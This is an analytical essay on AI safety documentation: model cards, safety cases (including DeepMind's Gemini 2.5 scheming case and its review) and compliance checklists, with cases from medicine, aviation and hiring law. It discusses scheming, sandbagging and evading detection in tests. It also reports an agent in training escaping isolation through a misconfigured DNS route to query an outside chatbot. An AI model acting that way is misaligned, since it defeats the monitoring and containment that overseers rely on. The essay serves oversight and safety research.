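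Epic replied that hospitals had to tune the model before using it. A different alert threshold would change the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but not the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds. In 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the model rely less on orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before use.

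Epic may well have calculated its original figure correctly. But a hospital could not tell from an AUC of 0.8 that the figure measured performance on a different task from the one its doctors needed help with. The Michigan team discovered this by testing the model on local patients whose outcomes were already known. Such testing is much harder for a general-purpose model, which has no single task.

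### Google's rule for successor models

Epic's customers had to work out for themselves whether the documented results applied to them. The 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), by contrast, gives an explicit rule for applying one model's results to later models. For each severe danger, Google defines a critical capability level, at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm without added safeguards, and sets an alert threshold well below it. If a model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next regular round of tests will stay under the critical level.

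The card covers a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 25 March and an update from 6 May. Google reran its automated content tests on the update, along with its independent child-safety tests and some of the cybersecurity tests. The card summarises the dangerous-capability results roughly as follows:

| Area | March version | May version | Conclusion for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Detailed knowledge, but not enough to complete key steps | N/A | Critical level not reached |
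| Cybersecurity | 21 of 48 challenges solved | 22 of 48 | Critical levels not reached |
| AI research | 0.73, where 1 is a good human solution | N/A | Critical levels not reached |
| Deceptive alignment | 2 of 5 stealth tests and 2 of 11 awareness tests solved | N/A | Critical levels not reached |

Google repeated cybersecurity tests because the March version had crossed the alert threshold for that area. In the other three areas, the conclusion about the May version is based on the March results and the rule. That inference was reasonable in this case, because testing every small update in full would be expensive and the May version scored much like the March one on most ordinary benchmarks.

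Whether the rule holds in general depends on the size of the buffer between the two thresholds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the critical level is 100 and the alert threshold is 70. A model scores 65, but the tests underestimate its real ability by 10, so it is really at 75. If the next model is 20 points better, it reaches 95 and the rule holds. If it is 30 points better, it reaches 105 and the rule fails. In general:

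underestimate in the tests + growth before the next tests < critical level − alert threshold

Google's explanation of the rule gives neither the size of the buffer nor the length of the interval, so an outsider can't check this condition.

The supporting argument comes from Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which assumes that general abilities grow fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data. The paper explicitly does not assume smooth growth over calendar time, because AI may speed up AI research. If that happened, a few months between tests could bring as much progress as a year does now. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers are working to increase some of the abilities that the rule relies on staying low.

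As a second safeguard, Google tests a model early when it shows an exceptional jump in ability. It did this for Deep Think, the model described in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (1 August 2025). The March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had been below the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Deep Think reached that threshold, and at first Google could not rule out that it had also reached the critical level. The company added safeguards, and later analysis found that the model had not reached the critical level.

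The rule did not fail, and Google did not rely on it for Deep Think. But in just over four months, Google's models went from below the alert threshold to a result that the company could not immediately distinguish from the critical level. If Google had classed Deep Think as an ordinary update, the card could have shown "N/A" beside "not reached".

A threshold's definition can also change while its name stays the same. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) revises the definition of "CBRN Uplift Level 1", the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, to depend on how much extra harm a model would be expected to cause. Under that definition, Gemini 3 Pro was below the alert threshold that the earlier Deep Think model had reached, although it did better than Deep Think on one set of biology tests and about as well on another.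 The new definition may be better, and Google disclosed the change, but someone who compared only the two tables of results might still conclude that the newer model was less capable.

### Tested versions and late cards

The tested model can also differ slightly from the released one. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind ran its full set of tests for these weapons on "a similar earlier version", and outside testers also worked on an earlier version. Google then used general benchmarks to check that the final version was not materially more capable, and ran limited extra tests on it for the weapons risks. Outside testers need time, so some gap is hard to avoid. The extra tests matter because general benchmarks could miss a change in a narrow dangerous skill.

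Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, points out that nobody outside a company can confirm that the system they are using is the one the company tested. Tang contrasts this with operating systems, whose developers can publish a hash of each component (a short code that changes if the file changes). A hash would reveal that a model had been swapped or updated, but it would not show whether the test results still apply once a customer has given the same model new tools.

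A card can carry over text as well as results. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (February 2026) reports a full new round of dangerous-capability tests, but ten of its fields, including known limitations, refer the reader to the card for Gemini 3 Pro. This is sensible for hardware but riskier for limitations, because the new model solved three tests of situational awareness almost every time, and no earlier model had solved them consistently.

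Developers sometimes publish a model card after the public has started using the model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had still not published a card, although it had promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to disclose its models' abilities and limitations. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a card was coming. It published the card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and said that a report on dangerous capabilities would follow. The tests may have informed Google's decision to release the model, but early users could not see the results when deciding whether to use it.

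A company can also decide that a model needs no report. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", according to Fortune. But OpenAI promoted it as more capable than GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's safety results could not establish how dangerous GPT-4.1 was.

### The case for publishing

A published claim gives outsiders something to test, even if the claim is wrong. The Michigan researchers could show a gap between the sepsis model's claimed and measured performance because Epic had given its customers a figure. Google's "N/A" entries show which tests the company did not repeat. Its cards also contain the evidence for most of the criticisms above, which a company that published nothing would have avoided.

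Margaret Mitchell, the lead author of the original proposal, still defends cards on these grounds. In November 2026 OpenAI published a card with test results for a model that detects images of child sexual abuse. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, including Mitchell, argue in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (2026) that platforms had depended on a handful of such classifiers whose makers disclosed very little. They say the card gives people the information they need to use such a system well and improve it.

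When Mitchell and her colleagues proposed model cards in 2018, they had in mind something close to a classifier with one task and errors that people can count. For a frontier model, a card works better as a dated record of what the developer tested and claimed. Anyone relying on it for a later version or a new use needs separate evidence that the results still apply.

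## Safety cases: when a structured argument rests on an unsupported step

A model card reports what a developer tested and mostly leaves readers to judge whether the results make the system safe enough. In a safety case, the developer has to explain in writing why they do. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, and carmakers, healthcare providers and others have since adopted it. In these industries, engineers are supposed to start the case when development begins and revise it until the system is retired.

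### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Suppose a bank wants an AI assistant to read customers' emails and draft replies, and its managers need to know that the assistant won't leak account details. A very small safety case could look like this:

| Part | In this example |
|---|---|
| Top claim | In the support office, the assistant will not send customers' data to outsiders |
| Argument | Data can leave only by email or through a web browser, and the bank has closed both routes |
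| Claim 1 | No email goes out until an employee approves it |
| Evidence for claim 1 | The mail server held all 500 drafts in a trial |
| Claim 2 | The assistant cannot use a web browser |
| Evidence for claim 2 | The assistant's settings, and 50 failed attempts to open a website |

The claims are statements that can be true or false, and the evidence is what somebody observed. The argument is the reasoning by which the lower claims together establish the top one.

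A defeater is a reason that, if true, would invalidate a step in a safety case. For example, employees might approve drafts without reading them. Holding the drafts would then protect nobody, even though the mail server did hold all 500.

Another defeater is harder to spot. A draft can contain a picture that the employee's mail program fetches from an outside web address as soon as it displays the draft. An attacker could write to the bank and trick the assistant into putting an account number into that address. The number would leave the office before anyone had approved anything. Both lower claims would still be true and the evidence accurate, but the top claim would be false because the argument listed only two of the three routes. Another 5,000 trials of the mail server would not reveal the mistake.

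Real safety cases have many steps. If a case depends on ten steps, and each independently has a 95% chance of being sound, the chance that all ten are sound is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A reader who checks any one step will probably find nothing wrong.

### What a safety case assumes

The bank's argument rules out hazards one by one, so it needs a complete list of them. Developers of a new frontier model have no accident records to draw on, so they have to imagine many of its hazards. If they miss one, nothing in the finished case shows that it is missing.

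The writers must also draw the system's boundary correctly. In the example, they considered the assistant and the mail server, but the leak went through the mail program on an employee's computer. Likewise, a sound case for an AI model alone does not automatically cover the model with its instructions, memory, tools and filters.

Finally, someone has to look honestly for reasons the case might be wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team would complete a convincing case for 98% of safe systems and 90% of dangerous ones, because it stops looking once it has enough support for its conclusion. A completed case then has a likelihood ratio of 0.98 / 0.90, or about 1.09, and provides almost no evidence of safety. Suppose a critic then rejects 10% of the cases for safe systems and 70% of those for dangerous ones. A case that survives has a likelihood ratio of (0.98 × 0.9) / (0.90 × 0.3),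 or about 3.3. This makes it stronger evidence than a case nobody tried to refute, even if the text is the same.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, examined the wider causes for the British government and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. The most likely explanation was that fuel had escaped during refuelling and ignited on a duct carrying hot air from the engines. Engineers had created this danger in stages over about twenty years, by adding ducts and later refuelling equipment.

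Three organisations worked on the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team commissioned it, the manufacturer BAE Systems carried out the first two phases, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

BAE Systems had listed the fire hazard from the duct as H73. But when it handed over its work in 2004, 40% of the hazards were still "open" and 30% were "unclassified", and H73 was both. Haddon-Cave found that the company gave its customer the misleading impression that the task was finished, and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The project team did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ supported the sign-off even though it had not read them and had sent someone poorly briefed to the crucial meeting. The project team then dealt with the remaining hazards itself and classed H73 as "tolerable" because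 it considered such a fire improbable.

Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already accepted the conclusion treated the safety case as paperwork. Its form gave them little reason to reconsider, because it had the same numbered list of hazards, rating system, formal handover and independent adviser that a careful analysis would have had. H73 ended up with the same label it would have received if engineers had inspected the duct, studied the fleet's fuel leaks and found the risk acceptable.

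The Nimrod case was only partly a silent failure, because people skipped steps and, according to Haddon-Cave, concealed how much work they had left undone. A customer who read the reports could have seen the open hazards. Once the project team had closed those hazards, they were harder to spot, because a reader would have had to check the evidence behind each rating.

Haddon-Cave thought that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230. He recommended that safety cases be shorter, that the people responsible for an aircraft write them themselves, and that they be renamed "risk cases" to keep attention on the danger. The Ministry of Defence has since rejected risk cases, according to Feakins and colleagues.

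### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known published safety case for a frontier model concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published it in 2025. Their top claim is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm in this way. This avoids the harder task of proving that the model's aims are good. In simplified form, the argument runs as follows:

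1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

Stealth here means the ability to get around oversight unnoticed, and situational awareness means the ability to reason about oneself and one's surroundings and act on that knowledge. Google DeepMind built five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, many of which require a model to find and remove a constraint on itself. According to its model card, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of each. The model is far from mastering either ability, but someone still has to judge how much of each a scheming model would need.

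The tests provide evidence only for the second step. The first is a theory about how harm happens, and no test of Gemini can confirm it. Suppose a reader gives the theory a 70% chance of being right and is 99% sure that the model lacks one of the abilities. If the two steps are independent, the argument has about a 69% chance of being sound. Raising the 99% to 99.9% with better tests would add only about 0.6 percentage points. The model may be harmless for some other reason, so the remaining 31% is not the probability of a disaster, but the safety case contains no evidence for any such reason.

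The second step holds if the model lacks either ability, but the two branches are less independent than they look, because a model that had both abilities and wanted to hide them could fail both sets of tests on purpose.

### The outside review

In April 2026, Barrett and colleagues published a review of this case. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months of work. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified the purpose of the top claim beforehand and could comment on a draft near the end. Each reviewer first read the case alone to reduce groupthink. The team then tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

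The reviewers could not settle what some of the main terms meant:

| Term | What the reviewers could not establish |
|---|---|
| "Severe harm" | How much damage counts |
| The AI model | Whether this includes tools, long-term memory, guardrails and other software around the model |
| "Internal deployment" | Whether this means a few teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees |

In another paper, Google DeepMind described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left it to society to decide which incidents qualify. The reviewers needed a more definite threshold, so they chose losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

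They then looked for counter-examples to the theory that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. Google DeepMind had supported it with a comparison to human employees, arguing that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging or taking over a company. The reviewers found no formal threat model or worked example behind this, and offered two incidents against it:

- On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The estimated losses in the UK alone were $2 billion or more.
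- On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

At both companies, a single change with access to an important system got past ordinary controls and quickly caused damage, even though nobody hid anything. A model with similar access might need only enough stealth to make one harmful change look like an ordinary mistake.

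The incidents have weaknesses as counter-examples. Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Losses from CrowdStrike's update exceeded it, but the case never defines "significantly" harming humanity, so a defender could argue that neither incident did so and that the theory stands. Both were also accidents, and overseers may be more likely to notice deliberate sabotage. Even so, CrowdStrike's update makes it hard to assume that human-style oversight prevents all severe harm.

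Google DeepMind cited expert consensus and two sources for the other required ability, situational awareness. The reviewers thought these showed that awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, but did not establish that "basic" awareness is the minimum needed for severe harm.

The reviewers also judged the probative value of the test results. They gave no likelihood ratios, because the probabilities would have been too subjective and the tests overlapped, and used five verbal grades instead:

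| Claim | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| The model does not robustly show top human-level stealth on these tasks | Moderate |
| The model lacks the stealth that matters in deployment | Weak |
| The model does not reliably show the aware behaviour that these tasks measure | Moderate |
| The model lacks the basic awareness that matters in deployment | Weak |

The claim has weaker support in the workplace than in the tests, since a model at work may have better tools and months of accumulated context. These grades are also expert opinions. The two reviewers who produced them found the exercise useful for thinking, but said its results were "not directly useful".

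Google DeepMind had listed several defeaters itself and said that the case would hold for the near future despite them. The reviewers objected that it neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. They also wanted the case to state which observations would invalidate it.

Some of the reviewers' other objections concern form. They applied Assurance 2.0, a framework that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped create, and criticized the case for joining its two branches with an "or". Readers who do not share their preference for that framework can give this objection less weight than the one about missing definitions.

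The reviewers could not tell whether Google had used the case to decide on the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro or had meant it only as exploratory research. They judged it by the standard for a release decision, which would be harsh if it was only research. They praised it as unusually explicit about its structure, evidence and possible defeaters, and thought its gaps reflected the state of the whole field.

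### Counter-cases

The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases. A counter-case is a structured argument, with its own claims and evidence, that a safety case does not justify its conclusion.

The first criticism concerns how test results were used. Google DeepMind had not proved that the model wasn't sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability), the awareness tests covered a narrow range, and the stealth tests were less independent of each other than their number suggested. More fundamentally, the top claim is that the model lacks certain abilities, and the reviewers argued from experience in other industries that behavioural tests alone can't justify a high-stakes release of a system whose workings are unknown.

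The second concerns human oversight. The case assumes that people would supervise the model roughly as they supervise employees, without describing how this would work in practice. Many copies of a model can work faster than any employee, produce more than people can read, and make the same mistake at the same time. Their supervisors may get tired of alerts, trust the model too much, or believe a misleading explanation.

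In the third, the reviewers argue that product tests are never enough for a system that could cause severe harm. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine also examine how a company develops its products and manages safety. The Nimrod's history supports this, since Haddon-Cave mostly criticised the conduct of organisations.

A skilled critic could write a counter-case against almost any system, including a safe one, so the existence of a counter-case is only weak evidence of danger. A counter-case is useful for the particular defeaters it contains, which the developer can then investigate. For example, Google DeepMind could answer part of the second counter-case by publishing who supervises the model's work and how much of it they read.

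### Does the method transfer to frontier AI?

Supporters of safety cases for AI often point out that dangerous industries have long used them. Feakins and colleagues accept that as a reason only if AI developers also adopt those industries' methods. They think developers have mostly adopted the name and the diagrams instead.

Some critics mainly object that frontier AI safety cases argue for safety after development, but engineers should build the argument throughout it. They point to aircraft engines, which are safe to use because engineers made careful decisions at every stage to reduce the chance of harm. Tests such as firing birds into an engine are only part of the argument. A typical safety case for a frontier model starts from the finished model and argues that testers found no dangerous behaviour.

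Feakins and colleagues suggest that developers could change a model's training to limit its knowledge of weapons, or consider whether a new design would hide the model's reasoning before building it. A safety case could record such decisions and the reasons for them. This is sensible, but the effect of a change in training data is much less certain than the effect of a thicker engine blade, which engine makers can usually calculate. AI developers would therefore still depend heavily on tests of the finished model.

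Researchers also found a missing step in one published template for AI safety cases. The template attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. Readers of such a case can examine the test results but have no stated reasoning to dispute.

The disagreement is partly about practice, since some early proposals did include development. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues wrote that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and counted design, training and safeguards as development. Feakins and colleagues credit them with briefly discussing the whole life of a system, but find that later work concentrates on release.

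Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has a more basic objection. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they harm the way people reason, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Safety cases could harm reasoning, for example, because someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will notice supporting evidence more readily than someone whose job is to report everything relevant.

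Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development, so they think Greenblatt is describing "paper safety" instead. But the Nimrod safety case came from the established tradition they want AI developers to learn from, and it still became paper safety. Better knowledge of that tradition would help with missing arguments and badly drawn boundaries, but it might help less when a team wants to release its product.

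One proposal for "pacing", or deliberately slowing AI development, would require a company to argue convincingly that a model will not cause harm or escape control, and to stop development if outside auditors were not persuaded. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. In Westover's view, auditors would therefore rely on unprincipled judgements while under great pressure to let work continue, and companies would carry on dangerously with a "stamp of approval".

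This conclusion depends on what auditors do with a weak case. If they reject every one, the scheme stops dangerous models and perhaps many harmless ones too. Westover lists an excessively long pause as a smaller worry. If auditors give in and approve weak cases, their approval adds false confidence. Westover also notes that a safety case about release covers only some of the danger, because someone could steal a model or the methods behind it before release.

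Defenders of safety cases value them mainly because other people can challenge explicit claims. The review of Google DeepMind's case is good evidence for this. Six outsiders working part-time found the step about human oversight, tested it against real incidents and showed which definition was missing, which they could hardly have done with a table of scores. However, their review appeared 13 months after Google first released Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by then the company had moved on to Gemini 3.1 Pro. To affect a decision, critics need to see the case while the developer can still change its plans.

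### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI has proposed bringing critics in much earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of AI capability.

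The guidelines partly answer the complaint that AI safety cases come after development. A Chinese news account, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes what the documents should cover. Developers should look for faulty training tasks that reward cheating, and track whether a model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test. They should isolate the model inside several layers, attack those layers to find weaknesses, keep tamper-proof records of the model's actions, and monitor it for known kinds of misbehaviour.

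The most unusual requirement is a dissenting report, in which another team member looks for flaws in the safety case and independently estimates the risk. The training team has to respond to it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run. The leaders in charge of the run are accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews.

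These rules address the weakness Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod safety case, which nobody was clearly assigned to try to prove wrong. A written dissent also gives busy executives specific points to check. But the dissenter works for the same company as the people who want the run to go ahead, and the training team has to respond to the dissent without having to satisfy the dissenter. A single veto can stop a run, but the leaders may all rely on the same documents and miss the same mistake.

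The company's internal oversight bodies should also be able to read the safety case, and auditors should have enough access to check it. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI should have a plan ready to pause all affected training. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models. Without that tracing, a fault in one safety case could spread to systems that have their own safety cases.

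An incident eight days before the guidelines appeared shows how a claim about isolation can fail. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes an AI agent working on a training task involving search. As in the bank example, the defences had left one route open. The agent sent questions to an outside chatbot through a badly configured part of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses.

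OpenAI's monitor detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but the job kept running for another two and a half hours. Under the guidelines, training should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. That rule might not have stopped this job sooner, because somebody responded quickly. A safety case that relied on this rule would need a further claim about how long people take to act after they acknowledge an alert.

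OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and added blocks at two independent layers. It has also built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, which shortens the delay after someone decides to act.

Less is known about how OpenAI uses the dissenting reports and vetoes. In September the company said it was putting the recommendations into practice and expected them to change. 卜's account gives no example of a dissenting report that altered a decision or of a leader who used the veto. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out three stages: research, staff use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞, a model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may halt training or hold back a release if the evidence is insufficient.

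The arrangement also depends on employees who are willing to disagree in writing. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that OpenAI had dismissed all three of them the week before. Jasmine Wang had co-led its safety cases programme. They dispute the accounts of their conduct that were circulating and say the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. The letter presents only their side and does not discuss the dissenting reports. But if employees are afraid to speak, a mild dissenting report could mean either that its author found few problems or that its author thought it unwise to press them.

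## Compliance checklists: when required documents stand in for safety

The writers of a safety case choose their own argument, whereas a legislature, regulator or standards body decides in advance what a developer must show to satisfy a compliance checklist. Checklists are therefore quick to use, their results are easy to compare between companies, and a developer can't leave out a step just because it is inconvenient.

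### From an aim to a tick

Suppose a regulator wants to prevent another incident like the July break-in at Hugging Face. The aim turns into a checklist item in stages:

| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Aim | A model under test harms nobody outside the company |
| Requirement | The developer isolates models during dangerous tests |
| Item | The company has a written isolation procedure |
| Evidence | A procedure that a manager signed in the past year |

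An auditor can confirm the evidence in a few minutes, and a second auditor will nearly always agree. But the company still passes the check if its staff ignore the procedure, or if the procedure overlooks a route to the internet. The regulator could ask for stronger evidence, such as a report by people who tried to break out, but that costs more and gives auditors more to disagree about.

A checklist's central assumption is that its items cover the ways the system can cause harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a checklist covers 95% of the danger from an infusion pump, and that meeting every item removes 90% of the danger it covers. About 14.5% of the original danger remains. If a similar list covers only 40% of the danger from a new AI agent, 64% remains, even though the agent also meets every item. Stricter auditing would help the pump much more than the agent. If it raised the share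 of covered danger removed from 90% to 99%, the pump's remaining danger would fall to about 6%, but the agent's only to about 60%.

### Surgical checklists

Surgery suits a checklist because many of its preventable errors are well known and recur. Staff complete part of the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist before anaesthesia, part before the first cut and the rest before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, they confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation before starting, and count the sponges and needles after finishing.

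In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues reported a trial of the checklist in eight hospitals around the world, with about 7,700 patients. The death rate fell from 1.5% before the checklist to 0.8% after it, and the complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The study had no separate control group, so other changes at the hospitals might explain part of the improvement. A later trial at two Norwegian hospitals addressed this by introducing the checklist to different surgical specialties in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, though the overall fall in deaths was too small to rule out chance.

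Results in Ontario were less encouraging. David Urbach and colleagues compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The hospitals had reported very high rates of checklist use, but the surgeon Lucian Leape suggested that many staff had not really used it, and that patients benefit from the actions on the list rather than from ticking the boxes. Ontario's low death rate also left less room for improvement, and three months may have been too short for teams to change their habits.

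Observations at five English hospitals supported Leape's explanation. On average, teams checked about two thirds of the items. At least one team member was missing in more than 40% of cases, and the team did not pause or concentrate in more than 70%. A completed form is weak evidence of safety if careful and careless teams complete it equally often. This can happen even when the items are well chosen, so good coverage is necessary but not enough to make a completed checklist good evidence of safety.

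### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants that surgeons put into about 300,000 women worldwide. In 2010, French inspectors followed up reports of ruptures and found that PIP had filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. A French court later convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud.

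The implants carried the CE mark, which medical devices need for sale in the European Union. For a high-risk device, the manufacturer must first get approval from a "notified body", an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. PIP used the German company TÜV Rheinland, which examined the implant's design file and the factory's quality system. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times, always with advance notice. It did not have any implants tested, and it did not examine PIP's business records, where purchase invoices could have shown which silicone PIP was buying.

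PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel before the visits, so an honest factory and PIP would both have passed. The certificate was therefore almost no evidence of which gel was in the implants (its likelihood ratio was about 1). More announced visits of the same kind would not have helped. Undercover investigators showed that the American Energy Star label relied on manufacturers' paperwork in a similar way.

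Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her PIP implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim. In another case in 2020, it accepted that a negligent notified body could in principle be liable to patients. French courts were divided at first, but in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, and litigation continued after that.

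The EU court's rule makes sense if the routine checks have a fair chance of raising suspicion. They had little chance with PIP, because the company knew when the auditors were coming and what they would look at. PIP committed fraud, but the German courts in Schmitt's case took the view that TÜV Rheinland had done what the procedure required, so its certification was a silent failure. The EU's current rules for medical devices require unannounced audits at least once every five years and tests on samples. These checks are much more likely to give a dishonest company a different result from an honest one.

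### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

TÜV Rheinland knew which product it had to assess, but a law that New York City began enforcing in July 2023 largely leaves employers to decide which of their tools need assessing. The law covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

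The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each group by dividing its selection rate by that of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and still comply with this law, though laws against discrimination also apply.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An employer with no report on its website might not use the kind of hiring tool the law covers, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition, or might be breaking the law. The researchers called this result "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell which explanation is true. For the same reason, the study can't give a rate of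 violations, but it does show that the public can be unable to tell who is obeying a law even when the law requires publication.

The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The auditors also made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls did not reach the right place. The city's low counts of complaints and violations are weak evidence that employers obey the law, because the counts would have been similar if violations were common and hard to report.

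### What AI rules require

The rules for frontier AI developers also consist mostly of duties to write, assess and report. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, covers how an organisation manages AI, and outside auditors can certify companies against it. Ziosi and colleagues point out that it mainly addresses narrow AI and was mostly written before frontier AI emerged. Developers of the most capable models can use the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026.

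| | Documents it requires | Results it requires |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An AI policy, risk and impact assessments, internal audits, and a list of the controls the company uses, with reasons for leaving any out | Progress towards objectives that the company sets; no maximum level of harm |
| EU code of practice | A safety framework, a report on each model and reports of serious incidents | The developer may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, largely by its own criteria |
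| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, a report with each new model, summaries of risks from internal use and reports of critical incidents | No set level of safety, but the developer must follow its own framework and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk |

The EU code comes closest to requiring a result, because a developer that finds the risks unacceptable has to stop. Under the other two, a company can meet every item without anyone deciding whether its model is safe enough. Lawmakers have a reason to require documents instead of a level of safety. There is no agreed way to measure the chance that people lose control of a model, so nobody could check a legal limit of, say, one in a million. Like model cards, required documents also give outsiders something to test.

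California can fine developers up to $1 million for breaking their own frameworks, so the quality of the promises in those frameworks is especially important. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. It is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to "consider" pausing development than a promise to pause at a stated test score, so the fine may encourage companies to promise less.

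### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, maps the company's safety practices to these laws. It serves as the framework that California requires and as the public summary of the one the EU code requires. It covers four types of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. An older document, the Preparedness Framework, remains the basis for how the company manages its most serious risks.

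A reader with a checklist could tick most of the expected topics, but some of the entries leave a lot open:

| Topic | What OpenAI commits to | What a reader still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | An "exploratory" approach with no risk tiers yet, relying mainly on monitoring after release | How much risk OpenAI would accept |
| Outside experts | OpenAI "may" ask for their input | Whether they will examine a given model |
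| Internal models | Covered "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets round oversight | Which models and uses qualify |
| Updating a model's report | A decision every six months on whether to update it for the most capable models | Whether a change too small to trigger an update matters in a new use |

Loss of control does have three tiers, although most of them are also exploratory. A model is in tier 2 if it can, among other things, reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. Such a model might be able to pass for tier 1 in the tests meant to classify it. The entry would then look complete even though the classification was wrong.

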